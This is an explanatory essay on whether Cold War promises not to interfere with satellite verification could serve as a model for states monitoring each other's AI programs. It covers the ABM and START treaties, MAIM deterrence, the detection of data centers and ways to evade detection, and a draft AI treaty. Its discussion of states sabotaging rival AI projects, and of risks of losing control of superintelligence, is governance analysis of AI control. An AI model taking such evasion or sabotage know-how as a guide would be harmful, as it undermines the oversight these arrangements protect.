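# Non-interference with national technical means as a model for protecting AI-enabled intelligence

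## National technical means and the monitoring of rival AI programs

National technical means of verification (NTM) are a state's own sensors and intelligence systems, such as photographic satellites, radars and equipment for intercepting signals, which it uses to check whether a rival is keeping an arms agreement. The state operates them from outside the rival's territory and without the rival's help. The phrase entered diplomacy in 1972, in the first strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, partly as a euphemism for satellite photography, which the Soviet government preferred not to discuss in public. In those agreements each side also promised not to interfere with the other's NTM. Washington and Moscow repeated the promise in later treaties, up to New START, which entered into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026. As that date approached, the Aerospace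 Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that the formal ban on interference would end with the treaty.

Some strategists now expect great powers to monitor each other's AI projects as closely as they once monitored missile fields. No treaty covers this monitoring, and AI systems already do much of the analysis. Whether it needs a non-interference pledge like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 depends partly on what verification involves and how much satellites ever contributed to it.

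### Collecting facts and judging them

Verification is how one state determines whether another is complying with an agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides it into five parts. The treaty text defines compliance. Monitoring systems collect data. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and build a picture of what the other side has. Political leaders compare that picture with the treaty text, and if they find a problem, they raise it with the other government. Monitoring is the fact-gathering part of verification. It can establish that there is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but judging whether the radar violates a treaty is a separate step.

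*Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that nobody could use them to guide a nationwide missile defense. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction in Siberia that did not fit the rule. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet builders chose the site for convenience, and that the radar could have done little for missile defense. The Reagan administration still pressed the matter hard. It had fair reason to wonder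 about other Soviet commitments, and the accusation was also useful because the administration had just announced a missile defense program that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation, after years of argument over what the radar's location meant, though the two governments never disagreed about the location itself.

U.S. procedure formally separates treaty verification from monitoring. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies usually supply a separate assessment of monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

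The treaties set up commissions where officials could raise complaints, but no neutral body judged compliance, and each government drew its own conclusions from its own data. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia would run their NTM, such as satellites and electronic surveillance, with or without an agreement because they want the intelligence, whereas on-site inspections happen only where a treaty provides for them. A treaty gives the monitoring country a shorter list of things to look for. Satellites and intercepts also collect plenty of information that isn't needed to judge compliance, about weapons and operations that no treaty limits, so Woolf separates the intelligence value of information from its verification value.

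### Deterring a rival's AI project

The idea that great powers will have to watch each other's AI projects owes much to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state racing to build such a system endangers every other state, because it may lose control of the system or use it to gain weapons and economic power that no rival can match.

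Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if they regard it as a bid for decisive advantage or as a serious risk of losing control. They call such projects destabilizing. Rivals will tamper with a project covertly if that is enough and attack it openly if it is not, using missiles as a last resort. The threat is believable because large data centers are hard to defend, and burying one would add years and enormous cost. A government that understands this will hesitate to attempt such a project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

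None of this works if rivals can't observe each other's AI programs. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage first among their methods, since saboteurs have to know what to target. They also want states to demand inspections and other kinds of transparency, because a data center that serves ordinary customers may look threatening to a rival, who could then sabotage it by mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a sympathetic critique, gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake a nationwide cloud computing program for a dash to superintelligence, and set off a conflict. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China pulled decisively ahead.

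MAIM is both a proposal and a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence as a strategy and list what governments should do to keep it stable. They also maintain that MAIM is already the default, meaning that rivals will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) combine the two claims in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that tendency into deterrence.

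The United States and China have no agreement against interfering with each other's monitoring of AI programs, and the US has done little groundwork for one. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, no US government office is yet responsible for extending deterrence to threats specific to AI, such as sabotage of AI infrastructure or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

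Because no agreement limits AI projects, there is no compliance to judge, so a state that watches a rival's projects today is monitoring them and cannot, in the strict sense, verify anything. It still has to make a judgment, and a harder one than the Americans faced over Krasnoyarsk. They had to decide whether a radar broke a rule, whereas under MAIM a government has to decide whether a project is dangerous enough to attack, with no agreed text to judge it by.

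### What shows from outside

Part of a rival's AI program is hard to hide. Developers train the largest models on many specialized chips, which draw electricity and turn it into heat. Data centers therefore need cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of detection methods, identifies this equipment as the feature that most distinguishes them from other big buildings. Owners also need building permits and publish documents about their sites. Analysts can combine these traces with satellite images to locate a large facility with some confidence. Small facilities are harder to find because they resemble ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings to search.

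*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ways a state could monitor a rival's AI program without its permission. The state could look for data centers in visible and infrared images, watch for unusual power consumption, search customs records for surges in chip imports, follow large payments for AI hardware, and encourage insiders to report what they know. For each method, the paper also describes a way to evade it, such as pumping waste heat into a large body of water or buying hardware through shell companies.

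The whole list, including informants and bank records, is classed as "national technical means". That is much broader than the Cold War usage, which meant satellites and other remote sensors. The difference matters because a promise not to interfere with a satellite is easy to picture, but it is much harder to say what the same promise about an informant or a bank record would require of the government that made it.

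The algorithmic part of an AI program is barely visible. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Better algorithms also matter a great deal, and researchers can often develop them on too few chips for any known method to detect reliably. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a partial example in January 2025, when it released R1, a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. AI Frontiers reports that senior American officials professed surprise. Scher also notes, however, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so a team that wants to push the frontier will eventually need more chips, which will make its work easier to detect.

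A site's purpose is the hardest thing to observe. Heat and power consumption show that chips are running, but little about what they are running. To learn whether a site is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions, a government would want the developer's code, plans or conversations, and it would usually have to intercept communications, recruit insiders or break into computers to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a government would need only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on the projects of most AI companies. A monitoring program that began with photographs of cooling units would therefore have to become something very close to ordinary espionage to determine what a site is being used for.

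### AI in the analysis, and intelligence for attack

AI-enabled intelligence uses AI systems to sort, fuse or interpret material from sensors, intercepts and open sources. In Woolf's scheme it belongs to the analysis stage, between the satellite and the political judgment. The main reason for using it is volume. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, has added more than 200 in recent years, and NRO (2026) calls the expansion of AI "imperative" because human operators cannot effectively manage so many.

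The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets imagery for the US government, already routinely circulates reports produced entirely by AI, with a standard notice to commanders that no human hands have touched them, according to its director in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that locates objects in images and directs analysts to abnormal activity in near real time. Analysts could use the same software to watch a rival's building sites for new cooling equipment.

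An error at this stage can spread widely. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The report was wrong, and an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated it with a large language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

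The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and it concerns one analyst's use of a language model, not a system built for arms control. Still, it is the closest recorded case to the false alarm that critics of MAIM worry about, and it involved the same two powers, the United States and China.

Targeting intelligence is information that a state collects or uses to decide what to attack and how. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir sells to the US military. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the system combines satellite intelligence on potential enemy targets, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts in one interface for military planners. The same article reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had paid to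 give its own analysts wider access to Maven. An agency that would be an obvious candidate to monitor a rival's data centers is thus working with the tool that planners use to review targets.

Arms control scholars noticed the overlap long before it applied to AI. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called verification "intimately connected" with the gathering of sensitive military intelligence. A photograph of a missile silo showed both that the silo existed and where to aim. The connection is tighter under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the monitoring state openly reserves the right to attack what it monitors. Knowing a data center's location and the layout of its cooling system helps a government judge how large the project is, and would help it just as much to shut the project down.

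### Two questions and three answers

The first question is whether the monitoring of AI programs can continue without an explicit promise to protect it, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for their satellites. The second is whether states can separate that monitoring from targeting, because a government has little reason to promise not to interfere with a sensor if it believes a rival is using the sensor to choose which data centers to hit.

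Some writers would make the promise of non-interference explicit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does so by borrowing the ABM Treaty's wording. Others would rely on unwritten tolerance, which fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that deterrence can hold "without lengthy treaty negotiations" once states recognize the situation they are in. Still others would drop the model because arms verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and AI, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), has no comparable method.

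## What the arms control treaties protected and what they left out

Washington and Moscow made their 1972 promise in Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May. Negotiators reused the article's three short paragraphs in later treaties for almost four decades, and several of their changes addressed disputes that the original wording had not settled.

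### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

In the first paragraph, each side undertakes to use its NTM to assure itself that the other is complying, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The paragraph covers monitoring only to check compliance with the treaty. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses, so the paragraph covered an American satellite when it counted interceptor launchers around Moscow, but not when it photographed a tank factory a few minutes later. Most reconnaissance satellites did both kinds of monitoring, and the text contains no rule for a sensor that does both.

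The treaties protect only methods consistent with international law. Satellites clearly qualify because no state owns outer space, but spy plane flights over another country do not, because states control their own airspace. The treaties give no guidance on methods whose legality is less clear.

In the second paragraph, the non-interference clause, each side promises not to interfere with the other's NTM when they operate as the first paragraph describes. The clause does not list forbidden acts. When American officials explained the same promise in New START almost forty years later, they gave destroying, blinding and jamming as examples.

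The clause bans interfering with NTM but not developing weapons that could do so. Since the late 1960s, the Soviet Union had been testing satellites that could destroy other satellites, and American critics called the tests a breach. The State Department disagreed in a report to the Senate that the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) quotes at length. Neither side had promised not to develop such weapons, so there would be a breach only if one side used them against the other's NTM.

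The negotiators also expected accidental interference. Article XIII sets up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments can raise complaints privately, and lists "unintended interference" among the subjects it can discuss.

The third paragraph bans "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM, but it exempts current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. Neither side therefore had to become more visible than it was in 1972, and a government that complained about a cover or a camouflage net had to show that the other side meant to hide something.

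The ABM Treaty does not define national technical means (NTM), the central term of Article XII, and never uses the word "satellite". By contrast, Article II defines an ABM system in detail, even covering launchers that are undergoing repair. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the treaty includes an agreement to limit the power of large radars, with exceptions for radars that track objects in space and radars that serve as NTM. The negotiators evidently thought the term covered more than cameras in orbit.

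The vagueness was sometimes useful. In April 1972 the American delegation named the two American test ranges for missile defenses and the one Soviet range it knew of, near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation would not confirm the list. It replied that national means were enough to identify the ranges, which left the Americans to identify them on their own. In October 1975 the United States found a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the American list. The Soviet government answered that a test range with radars had existed there when the treaty was signed, and the United States accepted Kamchatka as a test range.

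The two leaders signed the Interim Agreement on offensive arms on the same day as the ABM Treaty. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and its Article V repeats Article XII of the ABM Treaty almost word for word. Verification of the freeze depended almost entirely on NTM. The Soviet government supplied no figures for its forces, so the United States began the freeze using its own estimate of 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers, including those under construction.

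### Covered shipyards and a net over a silo

The exemption for current practices caused trouble almost at once. American negotiators had worried particularly about submarines, and in May 1972 they declared that they attached importance to how Article V applied to submarines during fitting out and berthing. In 1974 the United States saw a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet weapons programs. At a yard near Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, workers had put canvas and planking over large parts of the sheds where they assembled missile submarines. The Soviet government said it had covered such yards long before 1972, so the covers were a current practice and therefore legal.

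The State Department told the Senate that Soviet concealment had not prevented verification and had stopped spreading by early 1975. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that distrusted the talks, concluded that the Soviet Union had made the verification provisions "practically worthless" without breaking them. But the same paper reports 64 Soviet missile submarines at sea, two above the limit, so the covers had evidently not stopped American intelligence from counting them.

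Early in 1977 American intelligence noticed a large net over a missile silo that Soviet engineers were converting at a test range. The Interim Agreement limited how far either side could enlarge its silos, and a net could hide any enlargement. Soviet officials maintained that the agreement did not apply to this work, but they later removed the net. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, includes an understanding that neither side will cover its silos with shelters that impede verification.

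SALT II also defined deliberate concealment, as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, but this circular definition probably did little to clarify the term. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dropped the word "deliberate" and replaced the loose exemption with a narrower one, for cover that goes with normal training, maintenance and operations inside a deployment area. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, exempts cover at missile bases and deployment areas, and shelters that protect weapons from the weather. Article X of New START, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, keeps most of that wording and, like START I, expressly forbids concealment at test ranges. Under the later texts, officials could argue about where a cover stood instead of having to establish what Soviet shipyards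 had looked like in 1972.

An early scare over the non-interference clause came in 1975, when American analysts suspected that Soviet lasers had dazzled the infrared sensors on US satellites. Washington had to work out whether anyone had interfered before it could accuse anyone. The State Department reported that the source was a series of large fires along broken gas pipelines, and that American monitoring had not suffered. The Heritage Foundation passed on doubts from military analysts, who put the energy at ten to a thousand times that of a missile launch or a natural fire. Both had a stake in the dispute, since the State Department was defending its treaties and Heritage was attacking them, and the public record does not settle it.

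### Missile test data

During a missile test, instruments on the missile transmit measurements to the ground throughout the flight. A rival can intercept these signals, known as telemetry, and learn a good deal about the missile. If the testing side encrypts the signals, the rival cannot read the measurements. The 1972 texts did not settle whether encryption counted as deliberate concealment.

The first quarrel was over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that officially had intermediate range and so fell outside the 1972 limits. Critics charged that the Soviet Union had encrypted its test data in violation of Article V of the Interim Agreement. American analysts decoded some of the data. Heritage cites Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defense secretary, as saying they concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel instead, it could have reached intercontinental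 range.

The State Department saw no breach. It judged that the SS-20 could reach western Alaska from its likely bases but not the contiguous United States, and that the United States would notice if the Soviet Union tested a longer-range version. Still, the case showed why the signals mattered, because a missile carrying ballast looks the same as one carrying fuel in a satellite photograph.

As a compromise, Article XV of SALT II let each side transmit missile test data (telemetry) by any method, including encryption, but banned "deliberate denial" of the data whenever it impeded verification of the treaty. The treaty limited missiles' launch weight and throw-weight (roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them), and telemetry helps to estimate both. Encryption was therefore legal only if the other side did not need the hidden data to verify the treaty.

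That rule was very hard to enforce. The side that encrypted its test data judged first which measurements the other side needed. If the other side objected to losing a particular channel, it risked revealing which channels it had been able to read. The rule never became binding law, because the Senate did not vote on SALT II. In 1986 Ronald Reagan abandoned the agreement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, Reagan cited Soviet encryption of test data, along with a second new type of missile and too many launchers.

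START I instead required each side to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test, so nobody had to decide any longer whether a given measurement was relevant to verification. Neither side could encrypt the data, jam it, send it in a narrow beam or store it in a capsule for later recovery. After each test, the side that conducted it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and the data the other side needed to analyze them. As an exception, each side could encrypt or encapsulate its data in up to eleven flight tests a year, with a test that used both methods counting twice.

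The general ban on concealment did not end the dispute over encryption, which lasted about fifteen years until START I set a detailed rule that both governments could check. New START partly relaxed that rule. Under Article IX, the two sides exchange telemetry by mutual agreement and in equal amounts, for at most five launches a year.

### Opening the roofs

A non-interference clause only requires a state to leave the other side's sensors alone. Cooperative measures go further, requiring a state to make itself easier to observe. The clearest example is in the INF Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

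The Soviet Union also had longer-range road-mobile missiles, which the INF Treaty did not ban, and kept them under shelters. Article XII allowed the shelters, but each side could ask the other to display the missiles at a chosen base. Within six hours of a request, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters there, drive out the launchers with their missiles, and display them in the open. The missiles stayed there until twelve hours after the request, which left time for a satellite to pass overhead. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time, for at most three years.

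The missiles on display were legal. The display was probably meant to show that no banned missiles were hidden among them, since the same treaty also provided for permanent inspectors at factories whose products looked like banned missiles from the outside.

Other provisions restricted how each military designed, based and operated its own forces, solely so that the adversary's satellites could count them. SALT II used visible differences related to an aircraft's function to distinguish bombers that counted against the limits from similar aircraft that did not. START I confined road-mobile missiles to restricted areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each and a cap on the number of shelters. It required missile trains to follow one standard configuration.

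From the 1980s on, Woolf explains, the treaties also required data exchanges and on-site inspections, although each side still collected most of the information it needed with its own NTM. The exchanges and inspections confirmed what each side had inferred from satellite data. They were also the easiest parts of the system for a government to shut off, as Russia later showed.

### What the satellites settled at Krasnoyarsk

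The Krasnoyarsk radar was the hardest test of the 1972 arrangements. American satellites found it while it was still under construction, and Washington began raising it with Moscow in July 1983. *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the instructions Reagan approved for a review of the ABM Treaty and gives the details of the American case.

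The treaty required the radar to stand on the border and face outward, but it stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory toward a frontier 4,600 kilometers away. The Soviets said it tracked objects in space, relying on an exception in the agreed statements of 1972. The Americans replied that its antenna pointed at the horizon, where warning radars detect missiles, and that it would only occasionally detect satellites in medium or high orbits. The radar also filled a large gap in the Soviet network for detecting missile attacks.

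American intelligence could gather almost all of this from outside the country because the negotiators had limited early-warning radars by location and direction, both of which a satellite can photograph. If they had limited radars by intended use, the photographs would have proved much less.

Washington conceded this in the same instructions. Soviet negotiators had proposed sorting radars into types by their measurable characteristics. American delegates were to answer that physical features "as observed by NTM" would give only ambiguous results and could not reliably separate a missile-defense radar from an early-warning one. The two American positions can be reconciled, since a radar's direction is simpler to judge than its power or software. Even so, Washington inferred a radar's purpose from its features when that helped its case, and called such inferences unreliable when they did not.

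The Standing Consultative Commission was meant for disputes of this kind, but it did not resolve this one. The two governments discussed the radar in several forums, up to the level of the president and the general secretary. In 1988 the American delegation was to keep the review to a week at most, avoid technical discussions and tell the Soviet side that a second session of the commission that year was unnecessary. It was to demand that the Soviet Union demolish the radar's two buildings and destroy their foundations with explosives. It was also to refuse any trade for the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which Moscow had complaints about. If the Soviet Union would not agree, the United States would consider declaring a material breach, a violation serious enough to release the other side from its obligations.

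Moscow agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed much else in Soviet policy. In its case against the radar, the United States did not accuse the Soviet government of hiding the site or tampering with the satellites watching it. Article XII of the ABM Treaty worked in that respect, and American analysts could even see that construction had slowed.

### Ten clauses, all of them bilateral?

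The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of the verification measures in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used it to see what a future AI treaty might borrow. They found ten non-interference clauses and seven concealment bans, all in bilateral treaties. They therefore say that a multilateral treaty that left national technical means unobstructed would be new. They recommend one for AI, since states will probably want to do some of the monitoring of computing power themselves.

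Two multilateral treaties are exceptions to this pattern and would be precedents for a non-interference promise among many states. The first is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear test explosions and is open to every state. Paragraph 6 of its fourth article bars parties from interfering with each other's NTM, according to the US government's analysis of *Article IV*. The second is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* cites the treaty's Article XV as the basis for using NTM, and Michael Krepon, a specialist on space and arms control at the Stimson Center in Washington, lists the treaty in a 2010 essay among those with a non-interference provision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not name all ten of their treaties,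 so their database may leave these two out or classify them differently.

Extending the promise to many states in the test ban required compromises. Some governments had reservations about any mention of NTM and secured a reference to respect for the sovereignty of states. The United States regards the phrase as adding nothing to the existing duty to follow international law. Paragraph 6 also preserves each party's right to protect sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. The 1972 text, which two governments wrote for themselves, contains no such provision.

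Andersson Sundén and colleagues also write that the clauses "legalized" surveillance, which is too strong. The clauses protect NTM that operate within international law. They do not make an unlawful method lawful, and a government that objects to a particular kind of collection can still argue that Article XII never covered it.

### What is still in force

Krepon's list of treaties with the clause, brought up to date, runs as follows.

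| Treaty | Clause | Parties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Article XII | US, Soviet Union | Ended June 2002, after US withdrawal |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Article V | US, Soviet Union | Expired 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Article II | US, Soviet Union, then Russia | Renews every five years |
| SALT II (1979) | Article XV | US, Soviet Union | Never ratified; US abandoned it in 1986 |
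| INF Treaty (1987) | Article XII | US, Soviet Union, then Russia | Ended 2019, after US withdrawal |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Article XV | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states | Russia withdrew in 2023; US and its allies suspended it |
| START I (1991) | Article IX | US, Soviet Union, then Russia and others | Expired December 2009 |
| START II (1993) | Similar wording | US, Russia | Never entered into force |
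| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Article IV | Open to all states | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Article X | US, Russia | Expired 5 February 2026 |

Each non-interference clause protects only the monitoring of its own treaty and lapses when that treaty ends. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after George W. Bush gave notice, according to *ABM Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. The United States and Russia used that extension in 2021, so the treaty could not have lasted beyond February 2026 without a new agreement.

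Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, Russia stopped fulfilling the treaty's verification provisions, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. The American reports from those years are a fair measure of what NTM can do alone. The United States detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's central limits, but it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, because satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone.

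*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits for a year. Washington never formally replied, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The offer covered the size of the arsenals but did not renew the promise not to interfere with satellites. If the two sides have kept that promise since February, they have done so by choice rather than legal obligation.

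The Threshold Test Ban Treaty may still bar the United States and Russia from interfering with some of each other's national technical means (NTM). It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and renews automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. It entered into force in December 1990, so the latest renewal was due in December 2025, and neither government has announced that it gave notice. If the treaty did renew, the Aerospace Corporation's warning that the formal ban on interference would end with New START is slightly overstated. Even then, the treaty's ban would cover only NTM used to check the size of nuclear tests. If Russia jammed an American satellite over a missile field, Washington could reply that the same satellite also watches the Russian test site in the Arctic, but that would be a weak basis for defending the whole fleet.

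Krepon warned in a 2010 essay that if the Senate rejected New START, legal protection for monitoring satellites would rest on the test treaty and on two others that Moscow might leave, the INF and CFE treaties. The Senate approved New START, which extended the protection for fifteen years. The INF and CFE treaties have both since collapsed, the INF treaty at Washington's initiative.

The United States and China have even less treaty protection between them. NTI notes that China has never joined an agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms, which rules out most of the treaties in the table, and it was never a party to the CFE Treaty or the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. No new agreement is close. In February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador said that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, according to Liang. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the only text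 with a non-interference clause that both countries have signed. Neither has ratified it, and its clause would protect the monitoring of nuclear tests if the treaty entered into force.

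## The case for an explicit promise not to interfere

The United States or China could currently blind a satellite that watches its data centers without breaking a specific promise, and the other government would have to work out what had happened and why. Supporters of a written promise expect it to make that judgment easier and to give the two governments an agreed place to raise the matter before either acts.

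### Reading a blinded sensor

Suppose an American satellite loses its infrared picture every time it passes over a large building site in western China. The sensor may be faulty, the Chinese military may routinely dazzle foreign satellites over sensitive places, or Beijing may be hiding an AI project that it expects Washington to sabotage. If neither side has promised anything, dazzling a satellite is unfriendly but fairly normal, and Washington can conclude little from the incident. If both have promised to leave such satellites alone, a government with little to hide will usually find it easier to keep its word than one with a secret project, so deliberate dazzling becomes stronger evidence that something is wrong.

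Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose American analysts put the chance of a secret Chinese project at 10 percent. They think a government with such a project would blind the satellite 60 percent of the time, and a government without one would do it 20 percent of the time, out of general secrecy. If the satellite goes blind and they are sure it was deliberate, they should raise their estimate to 25 percent. If a promise lowered the two rates to 40 percent and 5 percent, the same incident should raise the estimate to 47 percent. The promise helps because it restrains the innocent government proportionally more than the guilty one. If it halved both rates, the analysts would learn no more from the incident than before.

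A stronger signal also does more harm when it is false. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government that thinks there is a roughly even chance that a rival is running a dangerous project may start planning an attack. Accidents can look like interference. By the State Department's account, the "dazzling" that alarmed American analysts in 1975 came from burning gas pipelines. So the signalling argument only works if the promise includes a quick way to ask the other side for an explanation.

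The recent end of New START shows the risk of having no such promise. According to *Nukes Without Limits?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the treaty's commitments gave Washington and Moscow confidence that neither was attacking the systems that warn of a missile launch. Now, if a warning satellite goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. The same confusion could arise over AI, because a satellite that photographs Chinese data centers very probably photographs Chinese missile bases too. If China dazzled the satellite to hide a cooling plant, the Pentagon might mistake this for the start of a war.

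CFR also quotes Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, who says formal commitments matter because governments that have negotiated an agreement share "an understanding that that matters" when one of them cheats. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, says that when information is lost, intelligence estimates widen into a range of possibilities and commanders ask for more weapons to cover the range. Elliott was talking about the loss of inspections, but a government that lost sight of a rival's data centers would probably react similarly, preparing for a larger program than the one that exists.

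States would have little reason to keep the promise except their reputations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties to an AI agreement could not switch off each other's chips, and concludes that they would then comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. Finke adds that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI keep benefiting from trade with each other, which is uncertain. A government that believes it is months from a decisive advantage has the least reason to care whether its rivals trust it. The promise would therefore do the most good earlier, while neither side is close to such an advantage and most suspicious incidents are accidents or routine secrecy.

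American negotiators seem to miss the complaints forum more than any other part of the old arrangements. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, called its commission "an all-important mechanism", and CFR lists both a renewed non-interference pledge and a standing body for disputes among the priorities for any new deal with Russia. The record is mixed, since the ABM Treaty's commission could not settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute in six years. But that dispute was about whether a radar was legal, and neither side had to decide anything quickly. A question like "did you just blind our satellite, and why?" is much narrower, and an honest answer would be useful within hours.

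### Article X of the MIRI draft

The fullest attempt to write the promise for AI is Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published the draft in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility.

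The article in the MIRI draft repeats the main undertakings of the ABM Treaty's Article XII almost word for word, including the non-interference clause and the ban on deliberate concealment, but it omits the exemption for current practices. There is a case for dropping that exemption, because the Soviet Union had used it to defend its covered shipyards, but the later nuclear treaties kept narrower versions. Without one, if a company roofs over its cooling equipment to reduce noise, its government can answer a complaint only by arguing that nobody meant to hide anything. That defense depends entirely on the word "deliberate", which the INF Treaty dropped.

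Another provision covers countries outside the agreement. Parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activities there and to support one another's NTM directed at those countries. For example, a member might host another member's ground station. The ABM Treaty had no equivalent because its two parties were only watching each other, whereas an AI agreement would have to deal with states that refuse to sign. The promise not to interfere applies only between members, so a member that jammed a non-member's satellite would not break it.

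Article II of the draft defines NTM, which the ABM Treaty never did. The definition covers satellites, aircraft, signals, thermal and other imagery, "cyber" capabilities and other remote sensing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definition. So MIRI kept cyber collection in the fuller November text, although the drafters leave it out in the notes to Article X, where they describe NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. The clause may not protect cyber collection even though the definition includes it, because the clause covers only NTM that operate consistently with international law, and it is unclear how much hacking would qualify.

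The draft leaves informants out of the definition and covers them in a separate paragraph. Under that paragraph, governments may not retaliate against people who report violations or enforce nondisclosure agreements against them, and must offer them and their families asylum. Some writers on AI verification instead stretch the term NTM to cover human sources. The draft's approach is better because a rule against interference is workable for a satellite, but a person needs protection from dismissal, prosecution and prison.

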